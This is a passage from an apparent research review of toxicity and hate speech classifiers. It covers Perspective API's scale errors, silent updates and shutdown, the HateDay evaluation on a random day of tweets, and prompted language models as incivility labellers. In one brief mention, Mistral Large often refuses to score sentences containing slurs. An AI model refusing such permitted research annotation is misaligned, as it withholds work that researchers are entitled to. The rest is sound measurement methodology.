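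To estimate the effect on moderation, Nogara and colleagues simulated a site that removes every tweet scoring above a threshold. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, the site would remove ten times more of the 10,000 German tweets than of their translations. Across all thresholds, the median increase in removals was 430 percent. They summarise this as four times more, but a 430 percent increase means more than five times as many.

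The study shows that German and English scores are on different scales, but it has no human labels to show which German tweets are toxic. Perspective may still rank German texts usefully. In a comparison the paper cites on German Telegram messages, Perspective had an F1 of 53.5 percent and a detector built for the purpose had 54.75 percent. The difference in scale affects comparisons between countries more. Nogara and colleagues mention a study that found German Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones, a difference that may come from the tool.

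Perspective made the opposite error on an abusive Hindi word, scoring it 0.10 while scoring the same insult in English 0.97 (Ghosh and colleagues, 2021, cited by Hartmann and colleagues). One word is weak evidence about Hindi in general, but a site using a threshold of 0.7 for both languages would have hidden the English insult and published the Hindi one.

### The same sentences, scored again

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving users a version number, and warned that it could not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into an opening, called the prompt, and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and use Perspective to score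 the text it adds.

| | Published scores (2020) | Scores from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences at 0.75 or above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report that the number of prompts scored as toxic fell by 49 percent, although the counts in the table give 46 percent. The text of the prompts did not change. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The new scores may well be closer to human judgement than the old ones, but the comparison does not show whether they are.

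The change also affected rankings of language models. HELM, a public benchmark, listed toxicity results for 37 models and did not rescore older results when Perspective changed. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the text in April 2023, the share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, though the least toxic models barely moved. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share of toxic text fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent.

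Comparisons of methods for making models less toxic had the same problem. One measure is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. For a method published only months earlier, this average fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent after rescoring. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and copied the older method's result from its paper would have credited the new method with an advantage that came from the update.

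If researchers score comments as they collect them, a forum may also seem to become friendlier in the month Perspective is updated. Scoring the whole collection at once avoids this, and Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the date of scoring. A published F1 score for Perspective applies to the version that was running at the time, and users usually cannot tell whether that version is still in use.

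### How researchers used the score

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques. In 83 of the others, Perspective is one of the classifiers under test. In the remaining 140 it is the measuring instrument:

- 50 study online discussion.
- 29 filter the text that language models learn from.
- 61 evaluate the language models themselves, usually by scoring their output.

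Perspective's errors carry over into the findings of these 140 papers. Using the score both to filter training text and to evaluate the resulting model can also hide the errors. Suppose a developer removes every web page that Perspective scores as toxic. Some of these pages are harmless texts in African-American English, which Perspective scores as more toxic than it is. A model trained on the remaining pages learns less of the dialect and writes it less often, so it gets a better score when the developer evaluates it with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues note that Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective, but acknowledge that their own evidence for this feedback loop is qualitative, so the size of the effect is unknown.

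Tests against human labels can be circular too. If a benchmark's annotators followed Jigsaw's instructions, a high F1 shows only that Perspective reproduces labels made under those instructions. Agreement between tools can be circular for a similar reason. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that Perspective's scores for tweets correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation tool. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so the higher correlation partly reflects a shared origin.

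### What Jigsaw did better than its competitors

Jigsaw was unusually open for the owner of a commercial tool. It released training data, research papers, descriptions of its models' performance, and code for measuring and reducing bias. It also acknowledged that its model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that name a group. Hartmann and colleagues, who are among its sharpest critics, warn against treating the amount of criticism of Perspective as evidence that it was worse than tools nobody can inspect.

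Perspective also compared well with academic detectors. Nogara and colleagues cite a 2019 test in which it did better than BERT-type models on standard datasets. On a random sample of real tweets, it beat academic hate speech models but still performed poorly. Its lead has narrowed or disappeared on some data. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained an open detector that outperforms it on the test set of Civil Comments, the dataset used in Jigsaw's 2019 competition.

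### The shutdown

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. The company stopped taking access requests in February and attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. After the shutdown, nobody can score new texts with Perspective, repeat a study that used it or test a published threshold on other comments.

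Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets, and some of the posts may no longer exist. Researchers also cannot use it to recover scores from earlier versions of Perspective, on which many published results depend.

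The team sets out ten requirements for a successor.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A version that researchers can cite and run again |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops working |
| Contextuality | The writer, the target and the preceding comments as input |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests for every language |
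| Independence | Open-source code, free of any vendor and of the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Public weights, training data and annotation instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition written together with the people affected |
| Accountability | Regular audits, with published results and corrections |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that one withdrawal cannot end the service |

A reproducible version would have let Pozzobon and colleagues distinguish changes in the models from changes in the tool, and testing each language separately might have exposed the German fault earlier. Using context is harder, because a tool that receives earlier comments and information about the writer and target must handle personal data about people who may already be targets of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between context and privacy, and they have no costed funding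 plan.

They find no existing classifier that meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirement. Detoxify is open but uses Jigsaw's definition and covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Users of open models such as Llama Guard can set the definition through written instructions, but the results then depend on wording that researchers may not publish.

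Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions. Meta set a precedent for handing over a tool of this kind in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, to the non-profit MLCommons. In its announcement, Jigsaw offers no help with migration and refers users to other tools that Perspective inspired.

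## HateDay: detectors tested on a random day of Twitter

Datasets built by searching for hate words miss hate speech that uses other words. According to *Addressing Content Selection Bias in Creating Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, existing detectors were less accurate on a dataset that covered hate speech more broadly.

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day. The detectors' average precision was 9.4 percent, compared with 40 percent on academic datasets and 87.2 percent on HateCheck, the collection of short test sentences. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because when hate speech is rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong even if its error rates stay the same.

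### One day of tweets

The tweets come from an archive of all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. Its compilers downloaded each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared, before Twitter had much time to remove anything. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew random samples in eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and from four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Tonneau, Quinta De Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, had already tested detectors on a representative sample of Nigerian tweets.

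Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7 percent of the tweets were hateful, so 720,000 judgements produced only about 1,700 examples of hate speech.

In a follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day, including a random sample of 30,000 for each language and country. They applied Twitter's policy at the time, which prohibited attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender. Under this policy, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful on average across the eight languages. The share is probably lower than in HateDay partly because the policy did not protect political groups.

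Annotators who read thousands of harmless tweets can easily stop paying attention. At a rate of 0.29 percent, a batch of 2,500 tweets contains about seven hateful ones. The team therefore hid four known examples of hate speech or other prohibited content in each batch, and sent the batch back if an annotator missed any of them.

Even so, the annotators often disagreed. The team's breakdown of 423 hateful tweets shows how many of the three annotators had called each one hateful:

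| Annotators who called the tweet hateful | Tweets |
|---|---|
| One | 169 |
| Two | 151 |
| All three | 103 |

The first author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, so that check presumably decided the final label of many of the 169 tweets in the first row. On average, an annotator had flagged about 61 percent of the 423 tweets. A detector that found 61 percent of them would have matched the recall of one trained native speaker.

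### Why rarity lowers F1

Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of hateful comments and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The table shows what happens when it classifies 100,000 comments, depending on how many are hateful.

| Share hateful | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
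| 0.7% | 560 | 4,965 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.29% | 232 | 4,986 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The detector treats each kind of comment the same way in every row, and its recall is always 0.80. But the number of hateful comments it can find shrinks from 50,000 to 290, while the number of harmless comments it can wrongly flag doubles. If *q* is the share of hateful comments, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless comments that the detector flags, then

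precision = *qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

At a prevalence of 0.7 percent, *f* would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.56 percent, or one harmless comment in 177, for half of the flags to be correct. Lowering the threshold to find the remaining fifth of the hateful comments would raise *f*.

Weighted F1 again hides the problem. At 0.7 percent, it is 0.97 for the detector and 0.99 for a program that flags nothing.

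The share of comments that this detector flags also barely reflects changes in hate speech over time. If hate speech doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of comments, the flagged share would rise only from 5.5 to 6.0 percent.

These calculations assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the prevalence changes, but on real data they don't. A random sample contains many tweets about things like breakfast and football that few detectors would flag, while the harmless tweets in a keyword-based dataset often contain the same words as the hateful ones. This should make the false-alarm rate lower on random tweets. But random tweets also contain kinds of hate speech that the keywords missed, which lowers recall. Measuring the combined effect requires a test on a random sample.

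### What average precision measures

HateDay evaluates the detectors by average precision instead of F1. To compute it, researchers rank the tweets by the detector's score, from highest to lowest, and average the precision at each hateful tweet. If three of 1,000 tweets are hateful and a detector ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and average precision is 0.60.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues chose average precision because it measures how well a detector ranks tweets at all thresholds, and because they consider it robust to class imbalance. It doesn't require choosing a threshold, which matters because one that suits a dataset with 30 percent hate speech would be far too low for ordinary tweets. Harmless tweets ranked below the last hateful one don't affect the score. If the list in the example had 100,000 tweets instead of 1,000 and the three hateful ones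 were still in places 1, 4 and 10, average precision would still be 0.60, while ROC AUC would rise even closer to 1.

But average precision still depends on how common hate speech is. Ranking texts at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the share that are hateful, which is about 0.7 percent on HateDay and about 69 percent for the English HateCheck sentences. The detectors' 87.2 percent on HateCheck is therefore less impressive than it looks, and their 9.4 percent on HateDay is about 13 times the score for random ranking. The drop from 87.2 to 9.4 shows that a HateCheck score is a misleading forecast of performance on Twitter. Because prevalence also changed, measuring how much worse the detectors are at telling hateful from harmless tweets would require a comparison at equal prevalence.

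### Results by language

In HateDay, average precision was 23.1 percent for European languages and 9.3 percent for non-European ones. Across the five European and three non-European languages, that averages about 18 percent, so these figures can't come from the same set of scores as the overall 9.4 percent. The two regional figures may come from the best detector for each language.

The follow-up gives a score for each language, using Twitter's definition of hate speech. The team compared Perspective's identity-attack score with up to five of the most downloaded open detectors per language, and the table shows the best result. The agreement column gives Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Krippendorff's alpha, for the three labels "hate", "offensive" and "neutral".

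| Language | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Average precision of random ranking | Average precision of best detector | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.6% | 31% | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.3% | 28% | 0.36 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.1% | 21% | 0.38 |
| German | 74 | 0.2% | 12% | 0.62 |
| English | 58 | 0.2% | 11% | 0.42 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.3% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.1% | 8% | 0.43 |
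| Turkish | 151 | 0.5% | 2% | 0.65 |

Perspective was the best detector in all eight languages and in three of the four country samples. Its average precision was 28 percent on tweets from India, 10 percent on those from Kenya and 5 percent on those from Nigeria. In the United States sample, an open English detector came first with 7 percent. Perspective gives German tweets higher scores than the same tweets in English, but this doesn't affect average precision, which depends only on the order of tweets within one language.

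Noisy labels cannot be the main reason for the low scores. The Turkish annotators agreed most, yet the best detector for Turkish scored only 2 percent. The Spanish annotators agreed least, yet Spanish has the second-highest score.

The scores are also imprecise, because a few top-ranked tweets have a large effect on them. In the Portuguese sample, moving the highest-ranked hateful tweet from first place to tenth would lower average precision by 2.8 percentage points, if the other hateful tweets kept their places further down. The gap between Arabic and German could therefore be partly due to chance, but the gap between French and Turkish is too large for chance to explain.

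### Offensive tweets and missing targets

The team looked for the causes of these errors and found that many of the highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, meaning they swore at or insulted someone without attacking a protected group. In the follow-up, these tweets made up 38 percent of the top 0.5 percent by hate score, on average across languages, which is 57 of the top 150 in a sample of 30,000. Hateful tweets often made up a smaller share.

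A hate speech detector that has learned to react to aggressive words can confuse "You are an idiot" with an ethnic slur. This hardly lowers its score on a dataset with many slurs and few ordinary insults. On Twitter, ordinary insults are much more common than hate speech, so they fill the top of the detector's ranking. Many of these tweets would count as correct if the goal were to measure incivility in general, which is one reason not to apply the HateDay scores directly to detectors of insults or vulgarity.

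Other false alarms were tweets that quoted or discussed hate speech, an error that HateCheck had also revealed. Some tweets would have been hateful only in a particular context or with slightly different spelling.

The targets of hate speech also differed from those in the training data. HateDay includes attacks on people for their politics, which the academic datasets largely lack, so a detector trained mostly on racism and sexism has few examples of political hatred to learn from. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the detectors' performance and how well the training data covered the targets in each sample. The amount of training data had no significant link with performance.

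This suggests that a developer should collect examples of the missing targets before adding more data of every kind, but the evidence is weak. If the correlation compares the eight languages, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.95. With eight data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the amount of data could matter considerably even if its correlation is not significant. Languages with better coverage may also differ in other ways, such as how well the underlying language model handles them.

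### How many tweets people would have to read

Average precision is a poor guide to whether a detector would help moderators. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) makes a similar criticism of F1, accuracy and AUC. Platforms must leave each post alone, flag it, remove it or send it to one of a limited number of reviewers, and a model with good scores can still send reviewers the wrong posts.

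Tonneau, Liu and colleagues therefore calculated how many tweets people would have to read, starting with the highest-scoring ones. To catch more than 80 percent of hate speech, they would have to read at least 10 percent of all tweets. In a sample of 20,000 tweets with 140 hateful ones, reviewers would read 2,000 tweets to find 112, so about 17 of every 18 would not be hateful. Without a detector, they would have to read about 16,000 tweets to find as many.

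The follow-up found that about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent by score. At a prevalence of 0.29 percent, a detector that flagged exactly those tweets would have a precision of about 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.08. Despite the low F1, it would reduce the number of tweets moderators had to review to find half the hate speech by a factor of almost 16, compared with reviewing tweets at random. It would be unsuitable for deleting tweets automatically, because about 95 percent of the tweets it deleted would not be hateful.

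Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues also estimated the total cost of such reviewing for the eight languages. They assumed that each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators read each tweet. Hourly wages ranged from 4.53 dollars for Arabic to 20 dollars for English.

| Goal | Moderators | Cost as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue | With one moderator per tweet |
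|---|---|---|---|
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 16.6% | 5.5% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 21,665 | 7.9% | 2.6% |

Engagement means likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. About two thirds of the hateful tweets had none, and 11 percent received 80 percent of the total. To prevent engagement with hateful tweets, the team multiplied each tweet's hate score by the natural logarithm of 1 plus its engagement and had moderators read the tweets with the highest results first. A tweet with a hate score of 0.4 and 50 interactions gets 1.57, so moderators read it before a tweet with a hate score of 0.9 and one interaction, which gets 0.62.

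Preventing most engagement would cost less than the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, which is 10 percent of a company's global revenue, but more than the European Union's maximum of 6 percent. Much of the cost comes from Arabic and Turkish, where detection works badly. For English alone, the cost is 1.3 percent of revenue.

These estimates are rough. An earlier version of the paper put the cost at 2.9 percent of revenue for preventing 80 percent of engagement and 60.6 percent for reviewing 80 percent of hateful tweets. The team has since changed its ranking formula and some wage assumptions, among other things. The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they review. However, at least two annotators agreed on the hateful label for only 60 percent of the 423 hateful tweets in the breakdown. If a majority of three moderators did no better, reviewing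 80 percent of hateful tweets would lead to action on only about 48 percent of all hateful tweets.

### Newer models and other days

The prompted language models in HateDay were small, so the follow-up added OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which received a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low. It answered only yes or no, so the team could not use it to rank tweets. Some of its false alarms may come from its instructions to count subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hate, while the annotators followed a rule about direct attacks and incitement to violence.

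Stronger models have come out since, but the low prevalence of hate speech limits their precision too. At a prevalence of 0.29 percent, a model that caught every hateful tweet and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would have a precision of 0.23 and an F1 of 0.37. To stay within that 1 percent, it could wrongly flag very few of the tweets on which trained annotators disagree.

Both studies cover one platform on one day, and hate speech may be more common after an attack or during an election. The follow-up's annotators saw only the text of each tweet. The samples are large, but they contain few hateful tweets, only 31 in the smallest HateDay sample. The country samples are less representative than the language samples because the follow-up could determine a country for only about a quarter of users.

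Testing a new model on exactly the same tweets is difficult because Twitter's terms prevent the team from publishing the text. The follow-up provides only tweet IDs, labels and model scores, so anyone who wants the text has to get it from the platform. By February 2023, about a fifth of the hateful tweets in the eight language samples were no longer available.

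## Large language models as incivility classifiers

When nine prompted language models labelled four sets of political tweets, the best F1 scores for uncivil tweets were between 0.56 and 0.68. Models often disagree about the same text, and rewording the instructions changes some labels.

### From codebook to prompt

The simplest method is to give the model a codebook written for human annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did this, changing little more than the output format so that people and models worked from the same rules.

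Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, used a model to measure toxicity in about 336,000 Reddit posts about generative AI.

1. They wrote a codebook with Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and rules for doubtful cases. Criticism of an AI company, for example, counts as toxic only if it is rude or insulting.
2. Three researchers independently labelled 766 posts and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 112 posts toxic.
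3. The team put the definition and rules into a prompt and ran eight language models on the 766 posts. Each model had to return a yes-or-no label and, for toxic posts, the target of the attack.
4. They compared the answers with the human labels, chose GPT-5.4-mini and had it label the rest.

The table shows three of the eight models and, for comparison, a program that flags nothing.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, toxic posts | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
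|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| *Flags nothing* | – | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.79 |

GPT-5-mini and GLM-4-32B have the same weighted F1, although GPT-5-mini finds nearly all the toxic posts and GLM-4-32B misses more than half. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the model on toxic-class F1 and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. But they chose it using the same 766 posts on which they reported its score, so 0.76 is probably slightly too high. With only 112 toxic posts, the true recall of GPT-5.4-mini could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.85.

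### Nine models on political tweets

Five of the 34 tasks in Hilbig's May 2026 benchmark concern incivility or toxicity. Each task has 500 tweets, and a different model came first on each. The table's last column is calculated from the three published scores, assuming that all 500 answers were usable.

| Task | Best of nine models | F1 | Accuracy | MCC | Share of tweets that are uncivil or toxic |
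|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility, tweets by members of Congress | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.563 | 0.848 | 0.515 | 12% or 23% |
| Incivility, political tweets (Rheault and colleagues' data) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.607 | 0.886 | 0.561 | 11% or 18% |
| Incivility, political tweets (Theocharis and colleagues' data) | gpt-5.5 | 0.682 | 0.812 | 0.551 | 28% or 31% |
| Impoliteness, political tweets | Gemma 4 31B | 0.631 | 0.794 | 0.503 | 24% or 32% |
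| Toxicity, Spanish protest tweets | Gemma 4 26B | 0.894 | 0.892 | 0.784 | about 50% |

Accuracy is much higher than F1 on the first four tasks because most of the tweets are civil. On the congressional tweets, the model gave 424 correct answers, but 375 of these were for civil tweets, and F1 does not count those answers. It found 49 uncivil tweets and made 76 errors.

Those 76 errors are either 12 misses and 64 false alarms or 64 misses and 12 false alarms. The scores do not show which, because F1, accuracy and MCC stay the same when the two counts are swapped. The model may have found 49 of 61 uncivil tweets or 49 of 113. If there were 61, a program that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.878, higher than the model's 0.848. If there were 113, its accuracy would be 0.774. Hilbig advises researchers to check recall on rare classes as well, and publishing the model's recall would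 show which split is correct.

The Spanish task has the highest F1 partly because about half of its tweets are toxic. The model found about 89 percent of the toxic tweets and wrongly flagged about 11 percent of the others. If only one tweet in eight were toxic and those rates stayed the same, the model's F1 would be about 0.67.

All five scores also overstate the performance a researcher can expect, because each comes from the model that did best on that test, and a researcher has to choose a model before seeing such results. Across the 34 tasks, the best single model had a mean F1 of 0.668, while picking the best model separately for each task gives 0.696, which Hilbig calls an upper bound.

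Chance accounts for some of the difference. On the congressional tweets, F1 has a standard error of about 0.045. If nine equally good models were each tested on a separate sample as large as the set of congressional tweets, the best would beat the average by about 0.07 by chance. The benchmark's models were all tested on the same tweets, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the gap due to chance is smaller.

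Hilbig wrote the prompts for these five tasks from codebooks or task descriptions and did not tune them for each model, so better prompts might raise the scores. But the tweets and labels come from public datasets, and if the models saw them in training, the scores may be too high.

### A graph network against twelve language models

Chen and Yu (2025), in *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, compared 12 prompted models with a neural network on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled for attacks, aggression and toxicity. They trained the network on 80 percent of a balanced set, with about half the comments uncivil, and tested on 10 percent.

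The network starts with 768 numbers representing each comment's meaning. It links comments whose numbers are very similar and gives each comment a minimum number of neighbours. One branch combines a comment's numbers with those of its neighbours, another uses the comment alone, and the network learns how much weight to give each branch.

The network had the highest ROC AUC on all three tasks and the highest F1 on aggression (0.892, against 0.877 for the best language model) and toxicity (0.910, against 0.898). On attacks, four language models had a slightly higher F1 than the network's 0.875.

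Unlike the prompted language models, the network had learned from thousands of examples how these crowdworkers labelled comments, and it could compare each comment with similar ones. Chen and Yu attribute its advantage to "structural context", but the links between comments depend only on their wording. They don't show who replied to whom, so the network had no more information about the conversation than the language models did. Training a network on the same labels without the links would show how much of the lead comes from the labels, but the results tables compare the network only with language models.

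The balanced test set also affects F1. Chen and Yu describe the original shares of uncivil comments, 11.5 to 14.7 percent, as the real-world rate, but the added comments from blocked users inflate those shares. Only 0.9 percent of random comments were attacks. The table shows what F1 would be at lower shares of attacks if recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, published | F1 if 13.5% are attacks | F1 if 0.9% are attacks |
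|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.879 | 0.886 | 0.883 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Graph network | 0.862 | 0.889 | 0.875 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Nova Lite | 0.927 | 0.608 | 0.734 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

Nova Lite, a small model from Amazon, has the lowest F1 in the published comparison because it misses two attacks in five. But it wrongly flags only about 4 percent of harmless comments, compared with 11 percent for the network, so it would rank first where attacks are very rare. The network might well overtake Nova Lite again if its developers raised its threshold for such a site. The published ranking holds only for discussions where nearly half the comments are uncivil.

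### Disagreement between models

Two models can have similar F1 scores and still flag different comments. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested four general language models, the OpenAI and Mistral moderation services, and Perspective on the same 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and one of 55 hateful phrases, sometimes followed by a call to action.

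Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Scores for attacks on "woke people" ranged from 0.417 (OpenAI's service) to 0.943 (Mistral's). The systems agreed more about attacks based on race, gender or sexual orientation than about those based on education, class or interests.

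These gaps come partly from differences in scale. Perspective's score measures toxicity, while the moderation services report confidence. The labels also depend on thresholds. OpenAI's service appeared to flag text above about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63, so text scoring 0.5 would be labelled "hateful" by OpenAI's service and "acceptable" by Mistral's.

Sentences with positive wording give clearer evidence that the models really disagree. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. Mistral's service seems to react to the group's name, and GPT-4o to what is said about the group. Similar differences appeared for praise containing racial slurs.

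Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see how each model scored it without one. A codebook might reduce the disagreement, especially about political groups, which only some definitions protect. The study has no human labels to show which scores were right, and its template sentences are simpler than real comments. Mistral Large, one of the language models, often refused to score sentences with slurs, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count them.

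*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that four language models changed some of their hate speech labels when the text included markers of the speaker's ethnicity. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that when models labelled hate speech while playing one of 16 personality types, both the model and the personality affected how often the labels differed from human ones.

### Changing the definition and the wording

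A prompted model's labels should change when the definition changes, but not when the same definition is reworded. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. For each of six concepts, they compared the labels from competing published definitions, and then the labels from paraphrases of a single definition.

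| Concept | Labels that differ between definitions | Labels that differ between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 40–47% | 6–12% |
| Terrorism | 22–41% | 11–14% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

A new definition always changed more labels than a paraphrase did. The models could also identify the rule that determined a label. For example, when a definition of protest required at least 50 participants, all three models classified a demonstration by about a dozen people as not a protest and cited the minimum.

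The percentages for hate speech look small because the 600 randomly sampled news comments contained little of it. No model labeled more than 3.3 percent of them (20 comments) hateful under any definition. Two definitions gave different labels for 17 to 30 comments on average, depending on the model, though some of these differences involved a third label, "indeterminate". A researcher who counts hateful comments could therefore get quite different totals from definitions that agree on 95 percent of the texts.

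Models may not follow a definition that conflicts with the name of the category. In a study by He and colleagues, cited by Mamaev and colleagues, macro F1 was 0.457 when models received only category names and 0.633 when they received a detailed codebook. When He and colleagues paired each name with another category's definition, every method fell below 0.20 in weighted F1. If a codebook uses "incivility" or "sarcasm" in an unusual sense, a model may therefore apply the everyday meaning instead. Researchers can give such a category a neutral name. They can also change one rule in the codebook and check that the affected labels change.

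Studies disagree on how best to prompt large language models. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that adding a few labelled examples to the prompt can make general models perform as well as specialised classifiers. But *From Specialization to Generalization* found no prompt with examples that performed as well as its prompt without them. In tests on Danish comments, *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that Mistral's performance collapsed with some prompts, including one that asked it to reason step by step, while Llama did fairly well with another style. A prompt's success with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another.

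### The word "you"

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested the newest models in these studies, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, on Civil Comments, the news comments from Jigsaw's 2019 competition. Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments and Sonnet a sample of about 61,000. Both answered the same four-option question as the crowdworkers. By majority vote, the crowdworkers considered 7.6 percent of the comments toxic. The precision and F1 in the table are calculated from the published flag rates and error rates.

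| Classifier | Comments flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.1% | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating comments from 0 to 100 | 7.5% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Detoxify | 7.6% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| One crowdworker, against the others' majority | 10.0% | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

For the 0–100 ratings and Detoxify, the researchers set the threshold so that the classifier flagged about as many comments as the crowd did. Detoxify did better than either Claude model, though it had been trained on other Jigsaw comments. Some other fine-tuned classifiers reached about 0.73, but they had been trained on Civil Comments labels, possibly including labels for these same comments.

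Many of the false alarms came from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12 percent of the non-toxic comments that did not contain "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51 percent of those with four or more such words. A single crowdworker flagged 6 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

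Overrating the toxicity of comments that say "you" can produce a false trend, because people use the word more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other. By the crowd's labels, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies, but by Haiku's labels it rose by 0.93 points. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the distortion in the sample. Higher overall agreement with human labels does not guarantee a correct trend. When the models flagged comments at the same rate as the crowd, the Claude models agreed with the crowd better than five open models did but still distorted the trend the most.

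Explaining in the prompt that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the false rise larger. Adding eight labelled examples slightly improved agreement with the crowd but also increased the distortion.

Haiku also wrongly flagged more comments when it saw the preceding one. Its false positive rate was 19 percent on comments shown alone and 27.5 percent on replies shown with the comment they answered. Crowdworkers, by contrast, were less likely to call a reply toxic when they saw the preceding comment. On a set of 9,903 replies, those who saw it called 1.2 percent toxic, compared with 7.2 percent for those who didn't.

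### Languages other than English

*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) notes that most earlier tests of GPT models on toxic language were in English. In Hilbig's test, a prompted model scored 0.894 on Spanish tweets, which shows that such models can do well in another widely spoken language, at least on a balanced sample. Small prompted models did much worse on GermEval's German comments, but both the models and the data were different, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to language. A fair test would use the same models, the same codebook and comparable comments in each language, and report human agreement for each.

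### When to prompt and when to fine-tune

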